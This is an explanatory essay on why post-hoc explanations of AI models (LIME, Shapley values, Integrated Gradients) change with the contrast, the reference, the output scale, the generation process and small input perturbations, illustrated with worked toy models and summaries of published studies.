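# Why explanations of AI systems change with the question, the level of detail, interacting factors and the purpose

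## What is a post-hoc explanation, and when is it brittle?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained AI model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It is usually a short list of the parts of the input (a loan application, say, or an X-ray) that raised or lowered the model's score, with a number for each. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for making such lists, but a change to the set-up that looks minor, or that the reader never hears about, can alter the lists a great deal. An explanation that changes in this way is brittle, and whether that is a fault depends on why it changed.

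### Models, questions and answers

To explain a trained model, we can treat it as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, a list of $d$ numbers called features, and returns a score $f(x)$. For a loan application, the features might be income, existing debt and years in the current job, and the score might be an estimated chance of repayment, which the bank compares with a cut-off. Training sets the numbers inside the model so that its scores fit past examples, and those numbers then stay fixed. A model that chooses among many labels computes one score per label, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose which score to explain.

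A simple enough model needs no separate explanation method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that such a model is its own best explanation. A deep network, with millions of interacting parameters, is too complex to serve as its own explanation, so people settle for explaining one output at a time.

They want such accounts partly because a model can be accurate for a bad reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen test posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk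 of the dataset, and the test score didn't reveal this because the test posts had the same quirk. People affected by a decision have other reasons to want an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what to change to get a different one.

Philosophers of science call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* takes both definitions from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 required the explanandum to follow logically from the explanans with the help of a law of nature. That theory ran into counterexamples, but the terms are still used. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses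 a looser definition, on which an explanation is an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that…?" For example, a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from machine learning, in which a network's classification of an image is the explanandum and a heatmap that marks the important regions is the explanans.

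Why-questions often leave part of their content unspoken. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question comes with a contrast class (the alternatives to what happened) and a relevance relation (the sort of connection the asker is after). "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "when that other one is straight", or "when it was straight yesterday", and the two call for different answers. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from a survey of social science that people always have such a contrast in mind. Räz doubts the "always": somebody may simply want to know how a score came about, and for a simple enough model there is a complete answer. The dispute matters less for the methods below than one might expect, since they build a comparison in. Their explanandum is one score of one model on one input, compared with some alternative, and that alternative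 is the *reference*: the input, or set of inputs, against which the method measures the explained one. (Many papers call it the baseline or the background.)

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's well-known objection to van Fraassen also applies to post-hoc methods. They complained that he put no limits on the relevance relation, so the positions of the stars could "explain" the time of a person's death if someone invented a suitable relation of astral influence. In a post-hoc method, the formula plays the part of the relevance relation. The formula is at least definite, but someone chose it when others were available.

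### Three methods

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all produce *feature attributions*, which give each feature a number $\phi_i$ for its share in the output. The shares add up to the difference between the explained score and the reference score, exactly for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients but only approximately for LIME.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of one input. It needs nothing from the model except scores. The user first divides the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. A string of ones and zeros, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, then records which components are on and which are off in a given copy, and $h(z)$ stands for the copy itself, with the "off" words deleted or the "off" patches greyed out. LIME draws many such strings at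 random, runs the model on each copy to get $f(h(z))$, and gives each copy a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it looks for the linear function $g(z) = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$ that makes this quantity smallest:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

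The sum measures how badly $g$ fits the model near the original input, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used a version that rules out any $g$ with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so that the reader gets a short list. The weights $w_i$ are the explanation. Someone has to choose the components, the distance, $\sigma$, $K$ and the number of copies, and the reader seldom sees these choices.

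**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Start from the reference, switch the features to their values in the explained input one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. Since a feature's effect may depend on which others have already switched, take the average over all possible orders:

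$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, $|S|$ is the size of the group, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two groups with one feature, and 1/3 for the group with two.

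The awkward part is $v(S)$. A model expects a value in every slot, so "absent" has to mean something. The plainest choice is to put the reference values, $r$, into the empty slots. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ instead as the score one would expect on average, given the features in $S$, and then list approximations to it. Their SHAP is a family of methods and a software library that estimate Shapley values for model outputs. Estimation is necessary because the exact sum requires $v$ for all $2^d$ groups, which becomes infeasible beyond about twenty features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The best-known estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with an intercept, no complexity penalty and a different weight for each copy,

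$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features switched on and $\binom{d}{|z|}$ counts the ways to choose that many out of $d$. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off, and this forces the fitted line to match the model exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights, over all possible copies, give back the Shapley values, and that no other attribution of this additive form has three properties they consider desirable. The proof takes the meaning of "absent" as given, however, so two people can both compute "the" Shapley values of a prediction and get different numbers.

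**Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the model's gradients along a path from the reference to the input. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. It is tempting to use the gradient at the input alone, and Sundararajan and colleagues show with a one-feature function why that fails. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$. The score climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is would get no credit for a score that it produced entirely. Their remedy is to travel in a straight line from the reference $r$ to the input $x$ and collect the gradient all the way:

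$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha (x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. In the example, the reference is 0 and the input is 2, so the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

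Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its class to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements. Such results help show which rules a method obeys, but users still have to choose the reference. Sarpong and Commey, who compare the main attribution methods in one notation, conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", which is consistent with the three formulas above.

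A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input, ideally as small as possible, that would have led to a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank turns down a loan applicant who has an income of £30,000 but would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

### A case where everything agrees

Let the model be $f(a, b) = 3a + b$, the input $(1, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$. The score to explain is 4, and the reference score is 0.

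For LIME, a feature that is "off" takes its reference value of 0. The altered copies then score 4 with both features on, 3 with only $a$, 1 with only $b$, and 0 with neither. The linear function $g = 3z_1 + z_2$ fits all four scores exactly however the copies are weighted, so distance and $\sigma$ don't affect the result. If $K$ allows two features, any two different copies, each with at least one feature on, are enough to determine $g$. The explanation is $(3, 1)$.

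Shapley values average each contribution over the two possible orders. If $a$ switches first, the score goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, so $a$ contributes 3 and $b$ contributes 1. If $b$ switches first, the score goes from 0 to 1 and then to 4, so the contributions are the same. The average is $(3, 1)$.

For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ at every point on the path, and each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are again $(3, 1)$.

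The methods agree because the model is linear and its features do not interact. Raising $a$ by 1 adds 3 to the score whatever the value of $b$, so the result does not depend on the order in which features are added, the path to the input or the copies LIME draws. In any linear model, a feature's share equals its weight times its distance from the reference, a rule Lundberg and Lee state with the average input as the reference. The agreement depends more on the lack of interaction than on linearity. The curved model $3a^2 + b$ also gives $(3, 1)$ by all three methods, although its gradient for $a$ at the input is 6. The example also assumes that all the methods use the same reference and the same two features. The following sections remove such conditions one at a time.

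### Four changes

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model scored the application too low. Four kinds of change can alter the explanation the applicant gets for that same refusal.

Someone may change *what is explained* even when the wording of the question stays the same. For example, an applicant asks why a bank refused her. If she is compared with the average applicant, her low income heads the list of reasons. If she is compared with people on her own income whom the bank accepted, her high debt heads the list.

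Someone may change the *granularity* of an explanation, meaning how finely they divide the factors. If a woman has three credit cards, each balance looks trivial beside her income when listed separately, but the three combined as "card debt" may well rank above it.

Factors may *interact*, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, the model might lower an application's score sharply for a new job combined with a large loan, but hardly at all for either one alone. A list with one number per feature has to split that penalty between the job and the loan. Different methods can split it differently, which is one reason methods that agree on $3a + b$ can disagree on a real model.

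Finally, the *purpose* may change, or more precisely the *end-task*, which is the specific decision or inference somebody uses the explanation for. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses age to show how much two purposes can differ. Knowing that her age counted against her doesn't help the applicant get the loan next year, since she cannot lower it, but it may be the entry she most needs to see if she suspects discrimination and wants to contest the refusal.

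### Why did the explanation move?

An explanation is brittle if it changes a lot after a change in set-up that its reader would think minor or would not notice. This definition covers three very different situations, and the toy model is enough to show two of them.

With the same function $f = 3a + b$ and input $(1, 1)$, moving the reference from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the shares from $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, because $a$ no longer differs from the reference. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and a reader who sees only the two lists of shares cannot tell. This silent change of question is a fault of reporting, because whoever published the lists left out the reference.

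If we go back to the old reference and retrain the model, it might come out as $a + 3b$. The score at $(1, 1)$ is still 4, but the shares are now $(1, 3)$. The model behaves differently, and a good explanation should show that even though the score is unchanged. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, similarly argue that where a model's behaviour changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computes, has to change abruptly too.

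The third situation is *instability*, in which the explanation changes although the question and the model's relevant behaviour stay the same. It is the only one of the three that is plainly a fault of the method. It can arise, for example, in a model with an interaction. Let $f = ab$, again at $(1, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, and let LIME draw only two copies. If they are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the scores are 1 and 0, and the line that fits them has weights $(0, 1)$. If they are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the weights are $(1, 0)$. Whether $a$ or $b$ gets all the credit depends only on the random draw. This example is deliberately extreme. Ribeiro and colleagues mention runs with 5,000 copies, and consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because nearby copies count for more. Bove and colleagues nevertheless list the random step among the known sources of unstable explanations.

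Explanations can be unstable even when the method that produces them involves no randomness. Sundararajan and colleagues propose as an axiom that two networks which give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions, even if their internal structures differ. They show that two established methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate this axiom. Both methods pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, so differences in internal structure can change the attributions even when they don't change any output.

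This three-way test is harder to apply than to state. Dembinsky and colleagues note that someone who sees an unexpected heatmap cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experimental check they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the data. Bove and colleagues add that the user may also be mistaken, since two inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar to the model.

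When two explanations differ, it helps to start by writing down the full question behind each one: which score, which reference, which features, and what "absent" means. If any of these differ, the disagreement is not yet evidence against the method. The next check is whether the model's behaviour has changed. A matching score on the explained input is not enough to rule this out, because all three methods also use the model's behaviour at other inputs, such as altered copies, partial combinations or points along a path. For example, the old model $3a + b$ and the new model $a + 3b$ agree at $(1, 1)$, but one extra run at $(1, 0)$ distinguishes them, because the old model scores 3 there and the new one scores 1.

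## How does the explanation change when a slightly different question is asked about the same output?

Even when the model and input are fixed, the question "Why did the model give this output?" does not specify which other output the asker has in mind, which other inputs to compare this one with, or which of the model's numbers counts as "the output".

### Why this label rather than that one?

Suppose a classifier has two features, $a$ and $b$, and three labels with the scores $A = 2a$, $B = 3b$ and $C = 0$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the scores are 2, 3 and 0, and at the reference $(0, 0)$ all three are 0. The gap between A and C is $A - C = 2a$, so the shares of $a$ and $b$ are $(2, 0)$, and $a$ accounts for the whole gap. The gap between A and B is $A - B = 2a - 3b$, so the shares are $(2, -3)$, which add up to −1 because B is one point ahead. Feature $b$, which had no part in the comparison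 with C, now has the larger share in magnitude, and it counts against A. LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give these same shares because the scores are linear, so the change is not a calculation error.

Explaining A's score alone also gives $(2, 0)$, but only because C's score never changes. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are additive in the score, so the list for $A - B$ is the list for A minus the list for B, or $(2, 0) - (0, 3)$. A reader can therefore work out the contrast from both lists, but not from A's alone. Attributions typically cover a single label, according to *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), a study of image classifiers.

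The problem is worse for language models, which pick each token (a word or a piece of one) from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, used the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives most weight to the last word, "from". That word rules out any verb without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", the important word was "dog". For "barking" and "walking", it was "stop", which favours a verb for something unwelcome.

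They adapted three existing methods for this purpose. The simplest erases one input token at a time:

$$S^*_i = \bigl[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(u \mid x) - q(u \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

Here $q(t \mid x)$ is the model's score for the target token $t$, $u$ is the alternative (the "foil"), and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ blanked out. A token gets a high value if blanking it out lowers the target's score more than the foil's.

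Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A grammarian would say that "teenagers" determines which word is correct, so a good explanation should rank it high. Across 12 such patterns, the contrastive explanations generally ranked the determining word higher than the ordinary ones did, for both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. The ordinary explanations did not always do better than random numbers. However, this test measures agreement with grammarians, and a model could get the word right for some other reason.

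They also collected 4,000 guesses from ten machine learning graduate students about which of two words GPT-2 preferred. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Contrastive explanations raised this to 65.6% with one method and 64.6% with another, compared with 64.0% and 63.1% for the ordinary versions. The gains from adding the contrast were statistically significant but only about 1.5 percentage points, even though the task was itself a choice between two words. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, the students were right at most 52.25% of the time, not much better than chance.

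*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found less need for contrastive questions, because naming an alternative label changed the explanations little. The study compared explanations with and without a named alternative for three language models, each in three sizes, on four text-classification datasets. It also asked people to mark the words that justified a label, and they marked similar words whether or not an alternative was named. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. With two labels whose probabilities are $p$ and $1 - p$, the gap between them is $2p - 1$, so naming the alternative doubles each word's contribution and doesn't change the ranking. This can't fully explain the result, because some of the datasets have more than two labels.

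Adding a contrast can thus change the explanation completely, as in the three-label example, or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to compute both explanations. Researchers who investigate errors have good reason to do this. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains the failures of large language models through the score gap between the wrong token and a plausible alternative, which cancels whatever the two have in common.

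### Compared with whom?

The alternative can also be a different input. Suppose the model $f = a \text{ AND } b$ scores 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its score of 1 at $(1, 1)$. From the reference $(0, 0)$, the score rises from 0 to 1 when the second feature switches. Each feature is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. From the reference $(1, 0)$, $a$ is already 1, so $b$ gets the full share of 1. Changing the reference for $a$ therefore doubles the share of $b$, even though the reference value of $b$ is 0 in both cases. In the linear model $3a + b$, changing the reference for $a$ did not affect the share of $b$.

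Sarpong and Commey use an equivalent example, the product of two features, and conclude that both answers are valid. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, apply the AND model to a moving company that hires an applicant only if he is male ($a$) and a good lifter ($b$). They prove that the Shapley values relative to a group of references are the average of the values relative to each member, which makes it easy to see what the group does:

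| Reference | Share of "male" | Share of "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Male only | 0 | 1 |
| Good lifter only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The applicants in the example | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The applicants in their example are 50% male good lifters, 40% men who are not good lifters and 10% women who are not good lifters. Being male therefore gets $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.05$, and lifting gets $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.45$. The model treats its two conditions identically, yet one looks nine times as important as the other, because few of the applicants are women. Anyone who checked this model for sex discrimination with the last row alone would be badly misled. (The figures shift again if the method replaces absent features according to their correlations.)

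Merrick and Taly conclude that the reference should be "consciously chosen by the explainee", the person who gets the explanation, and not treated as a technical detail. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with the work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's.

In one test, a model of loan defaults rejected a borrower with a high income, putting the risk of default at 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the difference, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, recent accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, but the other three now contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The sampling error was below 0.001,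 too small to explain these changes. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

An explanation can change substantially when the comparison group changes. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex contributed most to the estimate. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age contributed less, and his physical activity contributed much more because he was active for his age group. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, show that a feature's contribution can even change sign. In their two-feature illustration of a rejected applicant, one feature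 appears to protect against rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, but is the main cause of rejection when the comparison is with similar applicants whom the model accepted.

The choice of reference can also remove a feature from the explanation, because a feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets no credit. For example, comparing people only with others of the same age removes age from the explanation. Chen and colleagues regard this as an advantage for health advice, although it would also hide age discrimination. They found the same effect in images. With an all-black reference, black pixels got very little credit even where they looked important, and using 1,000 random training images as references largely fixed this.

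Many people avoid choosing a comparison by using the model's average output, $E(f(x))$. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that this turns the question into "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E(f(x))$?", and that there may be no actual case with that output. The moving company's applicants score 0.5 on average, but each one scores 0 or 1, so it is odd to explain why somebody got 1 "rather than 0.5" when nobody could get 0.5.

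Merrick and Taly's theorem offers an answer to this, because it lets us read the same numbers as an average of many comparisons, each with a real applicant. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that reading but doubt that averaging is a sensible way to summarise many contrasts, since people find some more meaningful than others. Merrick and Taly themselves give an example of the danger. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got an average share of 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest share of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects cancelled out in the average. The average is therefore a legitimate reference, but it is risky to use without looking at the spread.

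Leaving the reference unspecified doesn't avoid the choice either. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) note in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that anyone who simply runs the SHAP library makes the choice implicitly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that some other methods build a reference into their formulas, so their users never see an option to set. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values doesn't remove the choice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list many ways to apply the theorem to one prediction in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, with very different results, and their uniqueness proof covers a version in which the user has to supply the reference.

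People who do choose a reference deliberately may have technical reasons that have little to do with anyone's question. The features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) are signals from inside a network, and about 87% of their values are zero. The study uses the average as its reference for Integrated Gradients because, with zero as the reference, another method in the comparison would return zero for every inactive feature. This is sensible, but it also changes what can count as a reason. The absence of a signal can explain an output when the reference is the average, but never when it is zero.

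### Which number is "the output"?

A model that accepts or rejects loan applications may have at least three outputs: the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repayment to the chance of default), the probability calculated from them, and the decision made by comparing that probability with a cut-off. An explanation of one output may not work for the others, even though all three rise together.

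Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that it doesn't. They used a simple model in which two independent features add up to the log-odds, and computed Shapley values for a million simulated cases. When the spreads of the two contributions were 2 and 1 and the average log-odds were 0, the results were as follows:

| Outputs compared | Sign of a share differs | Most important feature differs |
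|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |

Which explanations disagree depends on how much the features vary. When the features varied very little, explaining the log-odds and explaining the probability gave nearly identical results. When they varied a great deal, the explanations of the probability and the decision were nearly identical instead. The explanations differ because probability is a curved scale and the decision is a stepped one, and both make features interact even if their contributions to the log-odds simply add up.

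In one of Kumar and Chandran's examples, a bank accepts anyone with log-odds above 0, and both of an applicant's features contribute 0.1. The first feature varies widely among applicants, while the second hardly varies. The two features get equal shares when we explain the log-odds, but the first matters more when we explain the decision. Once we know that the first contributes 0.1, acceptance is almost certain, because the second is very unlikely to bring the total below 0. Knowing only the second tells us little. Both results are reasonable, and Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people use. A rejected applicant should get an explanation of the decision, and an analyst who estimates default rates should get an explanation of the probability.

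Sometimes it is more useful to explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is, than its output. Chen and colleagues simulated a recording error in health data by switching body weight from kilograms to pounds for some of the years. The error was hard to spot in explanations of the predicted risk, but explanations of the loss showed it clearly among people who had died, though not among survivors.

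### When the output is a text

A language model produces its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in before producing the next. Its own words are therefore both outputs and inputs, which adds new ways for the question to change. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution should state a "contract" with five elements: the score, what is held fixed, the output to explain, the generation process, and the features eligible for attribution.

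Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". At least three contracts are possible:

| Element | Next word | Next word, prompt only | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of the sentence |
| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | the French sentence |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
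| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |
| Eligible features | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt | prompt |

Under the "next word" contract, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective like "noir" likely. When the French words are held fixed and only the prompt is eligible for credit, the credit moves to "black". Nguyen calls mistaking the first result for the second the *self-attribution fallacy*. For example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary would make this mistake by concluding that the source document played no part because most of the credit went to the model's own earlier words. That calculation divided the credit between those words and the document. To find out which part of the document contributed, the investigator has to hold the earlier words fixed.

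Nguyen measured how much such choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Nguyen used the first 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, with answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own generated words, 25% to the user's question, 10% to the system prompt (the standing instructions), and 36% to the formatting tokens that mark out the parts of a conversation. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and just over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

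Changing only the score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same token using its raw score (logit), its log-probability and its probability. The rank correlation between the explanations was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

The gradients show where these differences come from. If $z_t$ is the logit of the chosen token and $p_t$ its probability, then

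$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A log-probability thus has a contrast built into it: it sets the chosen token against all the others, weighted by how likely they are. A logit has no such contrast. The gap between log-probability and probability is subtler. At any single point, their gradients differ only by the factor $p_t$, which is the same for every input token and can't alter a ranking. But $p_t$ changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so stretches where the model already favours the token count for more.

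It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the change of score. On this model, the shares from Integrated Gradients missed the total they should add up to by a median of 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Nguyen traced most of the error to the switching between sub-networks, which makes the score jump in ways that gradients don't capture. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17% at 200 steps. The larger errors might change a ranking even when the score stays the same. Nguyen doesn't compare rankings for the same score, for instance at two different step counts, so we can't tell how far below 1 the correlation would fall if the question didn't change. The rankings still carry some information, since they beat random rankings for 91% of the targets in a test that removed tokens in order of their attribution.

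Nguyen also looked at a model that fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. For that model, the error generally fell as the number of steps increased, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the generation process. Nguyen acknowledges that the study is also limited by its use of a single attribution method, mostly a single model, and short factual answers. The 29% figure in particular might be very different for a long essay.

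Other recent studies of language models explain different scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the log-probability of an entire answer. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" risk, and leaves the formatting tokens out of its displays although they remain part of the input. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an unusually explicit definition of what it explains, which is how masking chosen prompt tokens changes the score of a fixed stretch of the response. It also specifies what replaces the masked tokens and which words stay fixed. The numbers from these three studies can't sensibly be compared, and readers can know this only because the studies define their scores.

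### Is every answer correct for its own question?

The natural reply is that nothing is wrong when the explanation changes with the question, because each explanation is correct for the question it answers.

For the small examples, that reply is right, as it was when the reference changed in $3a + b$, and better methods would not and should not remove the differences. The reply also applies to several attribution tools for language models that people often treat as competitors. Nguyen argues that these tools explain different things: one attributes a whole answer to the sources in the prompt, while another attributes a single token to everything before it, including the model's own words.

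As a general defence, however, this reply would justify any method, because any list of numbers is the correct answer to whatever question its formula defines. Kitcher and Salmon's complaint about the stars therefore applies here too. The reply is informative only if somebody fixes the question before seeing the result and the method then answers it accurately. Shares that miss their required total by half, for example, are not a correct answer even to the question they were meant to answer.

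A harder problem is that people's questions are often less specific than the distinctions the methods make. A translator who asks "why 'noir'?" can probably say whether she means the English sentence or the French words so far, but not whether she means the logit or the log-probability, because nothing she wants to know depends on it. If the two scores give different rankings, telling her that both are correct doesn't help. Kumar and Chandran's advice to explain the number that people use will sometimes settle which score to explain. Nguyen's contract won't settle it alone, since it records a choice without recommending one. When the use doesn't determine the score, it is safest to compute both rankings and rely only on what they share.

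An explanation can mislead readers when nobody states which question it answers. In the loan example, "credit score: 0.00" correctly describes how the rejected borrower compares with all applicants. But the borrower will naturally read it as a comparison with the people who got a loan, and in that comparison credit score did count against the borrower. The borrower ends up believing something false, even though the lender didn't lie and the method made no error.

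## Does an explanation survive a nearby input, a retrained model or a second run?

Suppose a bank and an applicant it refused agree on which score to explain, which reference to compare it with and which features to consider. The explanation can still change if she corrects a small error in her stated income, if the bank retrains its model, or if someone runs the explanation software again. The first two change the input or the model, but rerunning the software changes nothing the explanation is supposed to describe.

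### A nearby input

The model $f = \max(a, b)$ returns the larger of its two features, so it scores 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$. Only the larger feature affects the score, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first input and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit from $a$ to $b$ but leaves the score unchanged. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since with reference $(0, 0)$ its shares go from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$.

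A gradient measures slope, so it changes quickly wherever the function is strongly curved. For a smooth function and a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere. The score itself changes by about $\nabla f \cdot \delta$, which depends on the slope and hardly at all on the curvature. A change $\delta$ that runs along a level stretch of the score, but in a strongly curved direction, therefore swings the explanation and leaves the prediction where it was. (The model $\max(a, b)$ has all its curvature in the crease at $a = b$.)

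In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; conference version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for such directions. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and altered each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, in up to 300 steps, while keeping the network's label the same. Each step changed the pixels in the direction that most reduced the importance of the originally important ones, or that moved the centre of the heatmap furthest. In one case, they moved the focus of the heatmap from a truck to a cloud above it.

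Random noise also changed the explanations. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately. The overall shape of the heatmaps didn't change substantially, so a doctor glancing at one would probably see the same region highlighted, but a program that used the list of top pixels would get a very different list.

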